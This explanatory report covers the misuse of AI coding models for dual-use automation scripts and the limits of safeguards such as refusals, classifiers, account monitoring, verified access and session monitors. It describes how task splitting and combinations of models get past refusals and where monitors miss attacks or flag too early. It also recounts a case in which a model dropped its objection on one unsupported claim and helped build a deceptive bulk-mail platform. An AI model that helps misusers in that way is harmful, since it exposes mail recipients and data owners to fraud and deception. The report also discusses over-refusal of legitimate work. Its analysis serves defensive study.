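# How AI models that write automation scripts can be misused, and how well safeguards prevent it

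## Automation scripts, coding models and their safeguards

An automation script is a short program that carries out a series of routine computer or machine actions without a person doing each one. A typical example is a nightly backup script, which finds the files in a folder that have changed since its last run, copies them to a second machine and adds a line to a log. A form filler opens the same web page for each row of a spreadsheet, enters that row's values and submits the page. A server check contacts every machine on a list every few minutes and sends the administrator a message when one doesn't reply. Unix has had a scheduler for such jobs since 1975.

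Writing a script used to require at least some programming. Now a person can describe the job in ordinary English and an AI model will write the code. A coding assistant only writes or edits code, and a person decides whether to run it. A coding agent also runs the code, reads the result and continues towards a goal. Codex, made by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, is an early example. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes an agent that works in its own closed cloud environment, with the user's code loaded and no internet connection, and runs tests repeatedly until they pass. Because an agent may run a script without a person checking it first, a safety test that looks only at the model's final reply can miss the harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, therefore reports separate tests that score an agent's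 actions as well as its words.

The same scripts can serve theft, fraud or intrusion. A script that copies changed files to a second machine can make a backup or steal someone else's files, and a form filler can enter a clinic's appointments or open fake accounts. A request is dual-use if its answer has both legitimate and harmful uses, as is the case in much computer security work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for Codex users, notes that defenders and attackers use the same techniques to test systems for weaknesses and analyse malicious software. In mid-2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sorted the security requests it blocked into two groups: activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk activities with real defensive uses. An ordinary backup script fits neither group, which is part of what makes misuse hard to prevent.

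For some subjects, developers try to build models without dangerous abilities by removing harmful material from the training data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, an interim volume of an international review of AI safety, find this approach promising against complex harms such as weapon development. They also note that strong coding ability is highly valuable for legitimate work but can be misused in cyber operations. Developers therefore keep the coding ability and put safeguards in and around the model.

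### One request and four layers of protection

A safeguard is any measure, inside or around a model, meant to stop the model from helping with harm. (*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the term only for technical measures by developers.) Every known safeguard has flaws, so developers combine several, a strategy called defence-in-depth. Bengio and colleagues compare this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where a threat that gets through a hole in one slice is blocked by the next.

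How much a second safeguard helps depends on whether it misses the same requests as the first. If two safeguards each miss one harmful request in ten and their misses are unrelated, together they let through one in a hundred. If they both miss the same requests, they still let through one in ten. This is why OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from the other biology safeguards.

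Someone might ask a coding assistant for a script that runs every night and copies each document changed that day from an accounting firm's shared drive to a machine outside the firm.

The first safeguard a request meets is the model's own training. Developers train a model to refuse some requests by having people rate sample answers and adjusting the model towards the answers that rate well. They also attack their own models and train them to resist those attacks. The model can judge a request only from the conversation and any files or results that come with it, so it cannot check who is typing or whether the owner of the drive has agreed. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that this limits how well a model can judge requests in the grey zone, and leaves it open to users who invent a context. In the accounting firm's case, the model will most likely write the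 script, because nothing in the request looks malicious. OpenAI's example of a clearly malicious request is stealing credentials, whereas off-site copies are something a careful firm ought to have.

The request and the answer also pass through classifiers, separate models that score them for signs of prohibited use and can block them. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier first determines whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model checks it against a list of threats. The first classifier would probably not flag the accounting firm's script, so the slower model would not examine it. Because classifiers check the answer as well as the request, they help catch harmful answers to innocent-sounding requests. Some also read patterns in the model's internal activity while it is writing, but the developer learns no more about the user from this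 than from the conversation. Developers can also respond without blocking. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions that steer the model's reply, and in early 2026 OpenAI rerouted suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

Account monitoring lets the developer compare an account's requests across many conversations, where requests that look harmless one at a time may form a pattern. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to find behaviour that breaks its rules only in aggregate. The main target is task splitting, called decomposition in the research literature, in which a user divides a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI assumes in its planning that users can do this across sessions, accounts, products and tools. If the person who wants the copying script had spent the previous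 week asking how to avoid being noticed by the firm's IT staff, account monitoring could reveal the connection. The developer might then watch the account more closely, apply stricter settings or close it. OpenAI can also switch Astra to a more cautious refusal policy for accounts it rates as higher risk, so that monitoring results affect how the model behaves in later conversations.

Account monitoring often catches misuse only after the model has already helped, and one company's records don't show what the same person asked another company's model. When a business offers the model to thousands of customers, they can also look like a single user unless the business labels each customer's requests separately, which OpenAI allows.

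Access rules apply before a user enters a prompt, and much of their purpose is to relax the other layers of safeguards. Verified access loosens some safeguards for users whose identity and work somebody has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individual applicants must provide a government photo identity document, while organisations must provide their legal name, address and registration number. Both must describe their security work, and the higher tiers require further proof. Some activities, including extortion, are forbidden in every tier. Verification gives the provider evidence about a user that a conversation could not, but it doesn't show how that user later uses the model. OpenAI lists stolen accounts and work outside the approved scope as risks among its trusted users.

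These schemes also show that much of the protection comes from outside the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

The accounting firm's script does not require verified access, and the request passes all four layers whether it comes from the firm's administrator or from a former employee whose password still works. The two differ in whether they have the permission of the drive's owner. Many of the computer-security rules in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* depend on such permission. For instance, the policy bans bypassing security controls without authorisation and allows security testing on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. But permission is a fact outside the conversation, so the layers tend to miss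 this kind of request together, which is when stacking them helps least.

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, people can download the files and run or change the model outside the developer's control. The AI Security Institute considers most safeguards around a model, including rules on access, largely infeasible once the files are public. The model's trained refusals remain, but users can remove them with further training. In late 2025 Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so the weaker protection applies to quite capable systems.

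### What counts as a bypass

A safeguard bypass is any way of getting help that a safeguard was meant to withhold. A bypass that works through the wording of requests is usually called a jailbreak. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines jailbreaking only in terms of prompts, but a person can also get past a safeguard with a false identity or a borrowed account. Task splitting is also a bypass when it produces a tool that the model would have refused to write in one piece.

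If the former employee asks for the copying script and gets it, that is misuse without a jailbreak, because no safeguard was blocking the script. Jailbreak counts miss such ordinary requests, so they understate how often people get harmful help. They can also overstate it. OpenAI runs its basic jailbreak tests on the bare model, without the classifiers that surround it in use, so a success there shows a weakness in one layer. The company expects that any model of this type has some universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests without fresh effort, and says it aims to make them slow and laborious to find.

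Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model's help than with the other means available to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an uplift study as one that compares people who have the model with a baseline, such as people with ordinary internet access. A former employee who could have copied the files by hand in an evening gains some convenience from the script, while someone who could not have written a working program gains more.

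### Misuse, insecure code and planted instructions

People often confuse three problems with AI-written code, and a nightly backup script can involve any of them. The first is misuse, where a thief asks for the script in order to steal the files. The second is insecure code, where an honest administrator asks for the script and the model writes one that leaves the copies where any stranger can read them, so the user is among the victims. The third is prompt injection, where the administrator gives the task to a coding agent, and the agent reads a document in which an outsider has planted instructions to send the copies somewhere else.

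Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public collections of test requests for malicious code and found that the wider literature routinely confuses misuse with insecure code. Researchers study misuse by sending requests that are mostly open about their malicious purpose and recording whether the model refuses or complies. To study insecure code, they give the model routine programming tasks and check the results for bugs that an attacker could exploit. Many benchmarks presented as tests of code security only check for such bugs, so a good score on one of them is no evidence that the model would refuse a malicious request. Refusal is also not a remedy for insecure code, because the programming request is legitimate.

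Planted instructions are called indirect prompt injection. OpenAI distinguishes them from direct prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules, and the AI Security Institute treats them as third-party attacks, separate from misuse. Because the two kinds share a name, figures about prompt injection can be misread when they are quoted elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. That figure comes from prompt injection tests on models released up to July 2025, so it does not measure a would-be thief's chance of obtaining a harmful script.

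This report is about misuse. An agent may also overstep its instructions when nobody intends harm, and OpenAI uses a separate system to monitor for that.

### The two possible errors

A safeguard can fail by letting a model help with harm or by obstructing legitimate work. Refusing or blocking a legitimate request is called a false refusal, and developers admit that this happens. Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation, and it warns security professionals approved through its verification programme that they may still encounter refusals for work their tier allows. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is coarse and may affect valuable defensive work.

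Training a model to refuse more harmful requests tends to make it refuse more legitimate ones too, though not always. A refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that a model declines, so it means little unless the reader knows what was in the set. A model that declined everything would have a perfect rate on harmful requests but be useless. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Luna, a smaller relative of Astra, may score better against jailbreaks partly because it refuses more requests in general, including legitimate ones. A better model can reduce both errors at once, and OpenAI reports that Astra did so on its general safety tests. On biology, Astra answered dangerous requests more safely than its predecessor but refused slightly more harmless ones.

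Because harmful requests are rare, it is harder to balance blocking misuse against allowing legitimate work. Suppose that one request in ten thousand is malicious and that a classifier wrongly blocks one legitimate request in a hundred. It will then block about a hundred legitimate requests for every harmful one it receives. Wrongful blocks are also easier to notice than missed misuse. OpenAI asks Codex users to report flags they think are mistaken, and programmers whose work is blocked have good reason to do so, while a thief who gets a script has no reason to report the error.

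## Why a script does not show what it is for

The accounting firm's copying script got through every layer because nothing in the conversation could confirm whether the owner had given permission. Whether a script does harm can also depend on who owns the data and the machines, and on the scale at which someone runs it, and the code may not show any of these things.

### The backup that could be a theft

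A designer at a small firm might ask a coding assistant for a script that compresses the documents in a folder into one file every evening and uploads it to an online storage account. Each step has an ordinary purpose. Compression makes the upload faster and the storage cheaper, an off-site copy would survive a fire at the office, and nobody is using the files in the evening. A thief would want the same features, because a small upload attracts less attention, the files have to leave the building, and nobody is in the office in the evening to notice.

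The script is a backup if the folder holds the designer's own work and the storage account belongs to the firm. If it copies the firm's client list to the designer's own account, it is probably a theft, although the firm's owner may have asked her to use her account until the company had one. The two versions may differ only in the address of the storage account, which does not show who pays for the account or who else knows about it. They may even be identical. If the firm dismisses the designer on a Friday and the same script runs again on Monday, Thursday's copy was a backup and Monday's may be a theft.

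Scale also matters. The same script can send a newsletter to two hundred subscribers or spam to twenty million strangers. Contacting a server every few minutes to check on it is maintenance, but doing so thousands of times a second could put it out of action. The mailing list and the interval often sit in a separate file, which the user can change after the model has written the script.

People trying to define harmful software faced this problem long before AI models wrote any. In October 2005 the Anti-Spyware Coalition, an alliance of software companies, security firms and consumer groups, settled its definition of spyware and other potentially unwanted technologies. The definition covered technologies deployed without appropriate user consent or built in ways that impair users' control over, for instance, their privacy (The Register, 2005). An expert can look for impaired control by examining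 the program, but can't tell from the program alone whether the user consented. According to BetaNews' *Coalition Posts Spyware Risk Guidelines*, the coalition also acknowledged that some of the same technologies are beneficial when people have notice, consent and control. Its examples included remote-control features that let support staff diagnose faults.

Intention is also difficult to establish, so *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) leaves it out of its analysis. The paper still defines doped software as software with a function, hidden by the manufacturer, that intentionally favours some party against the interest of society or of the customer. One of its examples concerns Apple's phone software and customers who had gone elsewhere for repairs. The software's behaviour could have counted as doping if its designers had meant to mistreat those customers.

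### A mailing platform and one unverified claim

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, published a study of AI chat logs and coding sessions. Hackers had accidentally exposed the logs and sessions online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). In five of the sessions, a model built and helped run a large bulk-mail platform for one operator.

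The operator called the job "list cleaning." Businesses routinely do this to remove addresses that no longer work, and conventional validation services exist for it. His platform instead sent a real message to each address and treated successful delivery as evidence that the mailbox was active. It saved working addresses in a database for later campaigns. The project could handle tens of millions of records.

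The system had a queue for outgoing mail, a database of contacts, a record of deliveries and failures, and a dashboard, all of which a legitimate newsletter business would also need. The problem was that it was meant to send people notices about a privacy policy or an account update from a service they might never have joined.

The operator himself raised the question of legality. The model gave a good first answer, distinguishing a company that cleans its own sign-up list from someone who mails unrelated datasets. It noted that one dataset carried another company's name, that this company's customers had not opted in to the operator's service, and that the subject line implied a relationship that might not exist. It called the activity "phishing-adjacent". When the operator disputed the law, the model conceded the general point but kept its main objection, because US anti-spam law still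 prohibits deceptive headers.

He then told the model, without evidence, that the addresses belonged to about 50 million former users of his own service. The model reversed its assessment, declared the subject lines accurate and wrote that "the ethical question evaporates". The datasets still had other companies' names on them, which contradicted his claim, so the model came up with its own explanation that his team had probably just used those names to label batches of exported records.

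The model could have checked some of this. The names of the datasets were already in the conversation, and the model had just been reasoning from them. Elsewhere in the logs, the operator described the datasets as separate outside audiences, including one of 20 million shoppers. How much of that the model could see when it changed its mind would depend on what it had kept from the other sessions, but it was the project's main developer and had access to the server. With web search, it could also have found forum posts and blogs from 2009 to 2011 that describe the service as a social site that asked new members for their email passwords and then sent invitations to the people in their address books. These would not have disproved the claim about 50 million people, but they would have shown that some of those people may never have signed up. So even if the records did come from the operator's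 old service, the recipients might not have consented. The notices would still have been dishonest, because the operator had told the model that he was using them to test addresses.

The conversation could not establish other facts, such as where the files originally came from or whether a particular person had agreed to receive mail some fifteen years earlier. The operator had to provide only one sentence, when the model could have asked for sign-up dates or consent records for a sample of addresses. A determined liar can forge those, but forging them takes work and gives the model something to compare with the data.

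Better reasoning would have helped here because contradictory evidence was available, but it doesn't help when there is no such evidence. Even with the logs and hindsight, Talos's analysts found it difficult to tell, in the cases that involved security testing, whether someone was working for a client or had invented the client to persuade the model.

### Judging the request by its content

A stated purpose is easy to invent, so a model could ignore it. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) recommend roughly this in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They asked three leading models to collect files from cloud storage that probably held passwords and to erase the activity logs. All three refused, but they all complied when the same task had a different introduction.

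Linder and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably deduce intent from a request alone. They propose rating its technical content on five scales:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer contains
- how much it could help defenders
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

Content does carry some information about purpose. In one comparison, two requests asked for a way to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on network equipment. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same class, which does not imply malice, since many techniques have legitimate uses. But the experts who applied the five scales rated the Windows request as low-risk and quite common among legitimate users, and the other as medium-risk and quite uncommon. Linder and colleagues admit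 that the frequency ratings are highly subjective and would be better based on data.

Ratings like these give odds about a type of request, so the designer's backup script would get the same five ratings whoever asked for it. Under a policy based on content, everyone who sends that request gets the same decision. It is hard to change that decision with a false claim, which would have been useful in the bulk-mail case, but refusing the thief also means refusing the owner.

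### The argument from undecidability

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can, in general, work out what a program will do by examining it.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with a set P of texts that the provider permits. A filter passes a text if it belongs to P and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal. The rule that defines P may concern a text's form, such as whether it contains a word from a fixed list, or its meaning. The paper takes a program's meaning to be its behaviour, so a filter that enforces rules about meaning has to judge the programs a model writes by what they would do when run. To define "program" exactly, the paper uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computer algorithm.

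Rice's theorem, a result from the early 1950s, applies here. Every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour (one that some programs have and others lack) is undecidable, which means no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

The proof rests on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for all programs. A checker that could always tell whether a program will ever upload a file would make it possible. For any program A, someone could write a second program that first works through A's computation, without performing any of A's actions, and then uploads a file. The second program uploads a file exactly when A finishes, so the checker's answer would show whether A finishes. Since this would work for every A, no such checker can exist.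 The same construction works for deleting a file or sending a message.

Rice's original theorem concerns the results that programs return, but a program can do harm without ever returning a result. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) therefore proved the version used here, which concerns programs' actions, in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They also proved that if a model can produce every possible text, a perfect filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable. For an undecidable rule, any filter that stops everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

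Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no filter on a model's inputs or outputs can reliably detect impermissible programs. They argue that developers should treat misuse as a computer-security problem, to be managed with measures such as access controls and user monitoring, rather than as a machine-learning problem to be solved with a better classifier. Their other arguments include one about users who combine harmless pieces into an impermissible program.

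### What filters can still do

The undecidability result applies less widely than its wording suggests. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real computers and models, because computers have limited memory and models write texts of limited length. They argue that predicting what programs do is hard in practice anyway, as the long struggle to detect viruses shows. In *Position*, the later conference version, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) also concede that undecidability establishes only that some unverifiable cases exist, and that adversaries may not be able to find or exploit them reliably.

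Amer and colleagues worked out several cases in which exact filtering remains possible. If outputs have a maximum length, the forbidden ones form a finite set, so a perfect filter exists in principle, though possibly only as an enormous list that nobody knows how to compile. If every program stops within a number of steps that a checker can calculate from its text, the checker can run the program and observe what it does. Many automation scripts come close to this second case. The backup script goes through a finite list of files and stops, and any competent programmer can see that it uploads them. Writing a program whose behaviour is hard to predict takes effort, and somebody who only wants files copied has no reason to make that effort.

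The theorem's count of errors also leaves out how often each error occurs. Amer and colleagues show that, for any given pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and blocks permitted texts as rarely as one likes, say less than once in a million outputs. It passes the permitted texts in a large finite set of common ones and blocks all others. Infinitely many errors need not matter if they are on texts that nobody writes. But somebody still has to find out which of the common texts are permitted, and for an undecidable rule no algorithm can do this for every such set.

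A filter can be accurate on average and still let attackers through, because attackers choose which requests to send. If attackers account for a share α of all uses, get a forbidden output past the filter with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ with each success, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. For example, if one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, half of those attempts succeed, and each success causes a $20,000 loss, the expected loss is $1 per use, averaged over all uses, including legitimate ones.

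Malware detection gives an idea of how useful an imperfect filter can be. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes an AI system that takes software apart to judge whether it is malicious. Microsoft says the task "lacks a computable validator", so no program can confirm the verdict, and that many behaviours do not clearly mark a file as malicious or benign. According to SecurityWeek, the system classified 90% of a set of Windows drivers correctly and wrongly flagged 2% of the benign ones. On about 4,000 harder files awaiting human analysis, roughly nine in ten of the files it flagged were malicious and it wrongly flagged 4% of the benign files, but it found only about a quarter of the malware.

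Those last figures imply that more than half of the 4,000 files were malicious. A filter like this can help analysts with a queue of suspicious files. But misuse is rare among requests to a coding assistant, so the same error rates would make nearly all of the filter's flags wrong.

In a newer paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses puzzles that take a set amount of computation to open, which the model can perform and the filter cannot. They concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but answer that weaknesses once thought artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the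 Ethereum blockchain. They conclude that external filters cannot make a model safe and that its intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. They may be right about filters, but in the bulk-mail case the model used its own judgement and still accepted an unsupported story about where some addresses came from.

### Purpose is not part of a program's behaviour

The debate about undecidability concerns whether a program's behaviour can be predicted, but even a perfect prediction would not settle whether to allow the backup script. Its behaviour is easy to predict, and it is the same whether a designer is protecting her own files or stealing her employer's.

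Amer and colleagues call a rule behavioural if it treats two programs alike whenever they perform the same actions on every input. The backup and the theft can be the same program, so no behavioural rule can permit one and forbid the other. Rice's theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour that no procedure can always detect. But purpose belongs to the person who runs the program, and permission depends on what people have agreed, so even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not tell the backup from the theft by examining the program.

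If 10,000 people send a model an identical request for the backup script and one of them is a thief, a filter that sees only the request and the script has to treat them all alike. It can help the thief or refuse 9,999 honest people, and a better filter with the same information would face the same choice. That choice is easy for a backup script, but it becomes difficult when the possible harm is large and legitimate users still have a good reason to ask.

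This limit is harsher than undecidability in one respect, since neither more computing power nor a better model removes it. But it is easier to get around, because one outside fact can decide a case, such as the firm's owner confirming that the designer may copy the folder. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and user monitoring, which both use evidence from outside the request. This limit therefore supports their advice better than Rice's theorem does.

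Sometimes the people who know such facts can turn them into a rule about behaviour. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly if it observes every action a running program takes and can stop each one. A monitor cannot recognise "theft" as an action, but it can recognise an upload to an address that is not on the approved list. The designer's firm can write that list because it knows which storage accounts are its own.

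## How harmless pieces of code add up to a harmful tool

The backup script was a single program with two possible uses, but someone can also build a harmful tool from several programs, each of which would pass any reasonable check. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes such a case, which the company made public that October. OpenAI had banned ChatGPT accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups, after seeing evidence of the work in a Telegram channel for members of those groups. The models had refused openly malicious requests. The operator obtained pieces of code instead and, in OpenAI's judgement, probably assembled them into malicious software outside OpenAI's systems, where the company could not observe it.

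OpenAI calls the pieces of code "not inherently malicious", but the pattern of use was more telling than any one piece. The operator used a small number of accounts and kept returning to the same code in different conversations, which looked like ongoing development rather than occasional testing. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the longer report that contains this case, OpenAI places a meaningful share of hostile activity in the dual-use grey zone, which is why it looks for patterns of behaviour. Task splitting also appears in criminals' own exposed logs.

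OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave the group any capability it could not have got from public sources. The time the models saved the group would also count as uplift, but OpenAI published no estimate of it.

### Two models that are each safe alone

Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that users could combine permitted answers into a forbidden program. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, measured how often this worked with the models of the time. They gave only harmless tasks to a capable model that refused nearly all harmful requests, and paired it with a weaker open-weight model that usually complied with such requests but often couldn't carry them out.

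In one experiment, the goal was a working program with a security flaw that the user wanted, perhaps to slip it into a public software project. The experiment used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, making 300 goals. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and had the flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded about 3% of the time at best. Together, the two models succeeded 43% of the time.

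That was the largest jump. Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, succeeded 24% of the time by itself and 50% with Opus, so the benefit of a pairing depends much on what the weaker model can already do. In a second experiment, with 130 requests for hacking scripts, the best pair succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 11% for the best single model when asked directly.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether splitting the work could explain the gains by itself, by dividing it in the same way but giving all of it to one model. Mistral 7B's success rate on the flawed programs fell to 17%, from 24% when it was asked directly, which suggests that its gains came from the stronger model's contribution. But Claude 3 Haiku's success rate on the hacking scripts rose from 4% to 11% even without a second model.

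One model wrote the test problems and another marked the answers, because paying experts to mark 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Even some members of the research team struggled to judge the code without a model's help. Newer models have replaced all of those in the study, so its percentages are out of date, but its argument about testing has dated less. The capable model did nothing that a refusal test would count as a failure, and Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model could enable misuse without producing a malicious output.

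### One conversation, with everything in view

A model that receives only some of the pieces may not be able to tell what they are for. In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) tested models that received all of them. Their benchmark contains more than 10,000 malicious coding prompts in 13 categories, including ransomware. Some prompts are a single message, and others spread the project over a conversation with one model, which can read the whole conversation so far.

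On average, closed models, whose developers keep the model files private, refused between 13.0% and 54.5% of the test prompts, and open models refused between 2.5% and 49.0%. The closed models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. Refusal rates from benchmarks with different prompts are not directly comparable. The difference between a model's refusal rates for single messages and for conversations is more informative, because it compares the model with itself. GPT-4o's refusal rate was 45 percentage points lower for conversations than for single messages. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the gap was 54 points.

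When Zhou and colleagues trained nine open models further on examples from the benchmark, refusal rates on its test prompts rose by about 25 percentage points on average, according to the paper's tables (the text gives 21.8). Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's refusal rate rose from 49.0% to 79.8%. It also rose from 38% to 71% on a category of malware left out of the training examples, so the model had learned more than a list of known requests. On four collections of malicious prompts from other research groups, the nine models' refusal rates rose by about 20 points on average.

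The trained models' scores on general programming exercises changed by less than four points. But those exercises contain no security work that could be mistaken for an attack, so the models might now refuse more legitimate dual-use requests without any effect on these scores.

### Vulnerable software from ordinary tasks

*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studies projects in which nobody expresses harmful intent at any point. The result is ordinary business software with a security hole that an attacker can use later, rather than malware. The attacker is someone who can add jobs to a software team's task list, such as a malicious employee. A coding agent creates the hole by carrying out those jobs.

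The benchmark, published in May 2026 and revised that September, has 199 sets of three routine-looking tasks. For each set, Steinberg and Gal wrote a program that attacks the finished software, so confirming a vulnerability did not depend on anyone's opinion. They tested nine coding agents from six companies. The agents produced exploitable software in 53% to 86% of the sets and refused only twice in the whole experiment.

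Four of the agents also received each project as a single request. The two Claude agents mostly refused, while the two OpenAI agents mostly wrote a secure version. In a third setup, agents again did the three tasks one by one but kept the whole conversation in memory. The table shows how often each agent produced exploitable software.

| Coding agent | One request for everything | Three tasks, no memory of earlier conversations | Three tasks, full memory |
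|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 59% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 53% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-5.3 | 20% | 86% | 63% |

An agent can have every piece of code in front of it and still fail to consider what the pieces do together. Giving the agents full memory of the earlier tasks did not bring the last column close to the first, so forgetting was not the only reason they failed. Steinberg and Gal say that memory closes about half of the gap for the median agent, but the figures for these four agents work out to between 4% and 35%.

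The instructions made a larger difference when models reviewed the finished code. Reviewers told to act as senior engineers approved about a quarter of the exploitable changes. When Steinberg and Gal told five of the reviewers to look for ways to attack the code, those five missed between 3% and 18% of the exploitable changes. One of them, a small open-weight model that cost about a tenth of a cent per review, caught 88% and wrongly objected to 4.6% of 608 real changes from public projects.

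These percentages do not describe everyday programming, because Steinberg and Gal started with about 400 candidate sets and kept the 199 that met their criteria, which included a reliable attack. They also did not test the stricter reviewers against an attacker who knew about those reviewers.

The reviewers also had an advantage over an AI provider, because in this benchmark all the pieces end up in the company's own software, where somebody can inspect the result. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) points out that when a user collects pieces for a malicious tool, only the user has the finished tool. The provider has to work out what it might be from the requests and answers.

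### Why five requests tell more than one

Bayes' rule shows how much a series of weak clues can add up to. It starts with the odds that a user is a misuser before anyone has looked at a request. Each request then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a misuser is to send that request than an ordinary user. For n independent requests with the same ratio L:

odds after n requests = prior odds × Lⁿ

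In an invented example, there is one misuser for every 1,000 ordinary users, and a misuser is three times as likely as an ordinary user to make each request. After one request, the odds that the user is a misuser are 3 to 1,000, a probability of 3/1,003, or about 0.3%.

Five such requests multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243. The odds are then 243 to 1,000, which is a probability of 243/1,243, or about 20%. That is too low to accuse anyone, since about four out of five people with this record are innocent, but it would justify a closer look. Two more requests would raise the probability to 69%. A check that assesses each message separately would still put it at 0.3% after the seventh.

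This calculation assumes that the requests are independent, meaning that among ordinary users, having sent one makes a person no more likely to send the next, and the same among misusers. In practice, an honest administrator setting up a backup system will ask a string of related questions, so after the first, the others are hardly surprising. If the first request has a ratio of 3 and each of the next four a ratio of only 1.2, the probability of misuse after five requests is about 0.6%, instead of the 20% that independence would give. Some requests even lower the probability, because ordinary users send them more often than misusers do. A monitor that treated every related question as independent evidence would wrongly flag many people who were just working on one project.

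### Monitors that judge a whole session

A session-level monitor is a separate model that reads the conversation so far after each addition and rates how suspicious it looks as a whole. Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed lightweight monitors of this kind in 2025, and Steinberg and Gal give the monitors' detection rate as about 93%. Such a monitor only has to look for misuse, much like the reviewers who did better once they were told to look for attacks, whereas the agents with full memory in MOSAIC-Bench had a programming task to finish.

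In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested these monitors and others on simulated conversations between users and agents. They took 582 harmful projects, each already split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless ones from the dataset of Yueh-Han and colleagues. They set each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. At that setting, a monitor given the whole conversation caught 96% of the harmful projects, and one given only the agent's latest message caught 78%. Two versions of the monitor from Yueh-Han and colleagues caught 94% and 95%.

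The 78% is suspiciously good, because a monitor that saw one step at a time should have done much worse if every step had looked harmless by itself. Many of the simulated conversations probably contained a message that revealed the project's harmful purpose, and a careful criminal might not send one. Pramod and colleagues say that good results on their benchmark don't show how a monitor would perform against a deliberate adversary. A single model also wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools.

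Because misuse is rare, a monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate would be hard to use in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer classifiers, which judge each answer in the context of its conversation, flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. This figure indicates how few flags a provider may want, but the classifiers were built for questions about weapons, so it doesn't show whether a monitor for split-up coding projects could achieve a similar rate.

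Monitors also struggle to flag misuse at the right time. Pramod and colleagues counted a monitor's first flag as well timed if it came after the agent had committed to something harmful but before it had carried out the final goal. The best monitor did this in half of the harmful conversations. The one that caught 96% did it in only 17%, mostly because it flagged too early, often at preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. An early flag can still prevent the harm, but the provider would be stopping someone who had not yet done anything wrong, and would have little evidence to justify it if the person complained.

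The monitors also wrongly flagged some refusals. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations and changed each copy so that the agent declined the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, even monitors instructed to judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, although the agent had done nothing harmful. Their judgments still depended partly on how the conversation sounded.

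### Work spread over sessions, accounts and companies

A monitor that reads one conversation has no information about the user's previous one. Isak and Dressman measured how much this matters with nine recent models and two harmful projects, one digital and one physical. They counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of what the project required. The average success rate was 18.7% when the model received all the parts in one message, 26% when they came one after another in a conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. For some models, including GPT-5.4, spreading out the work did not meaningfully raise the success rate. Two projects are too few to rank the models.

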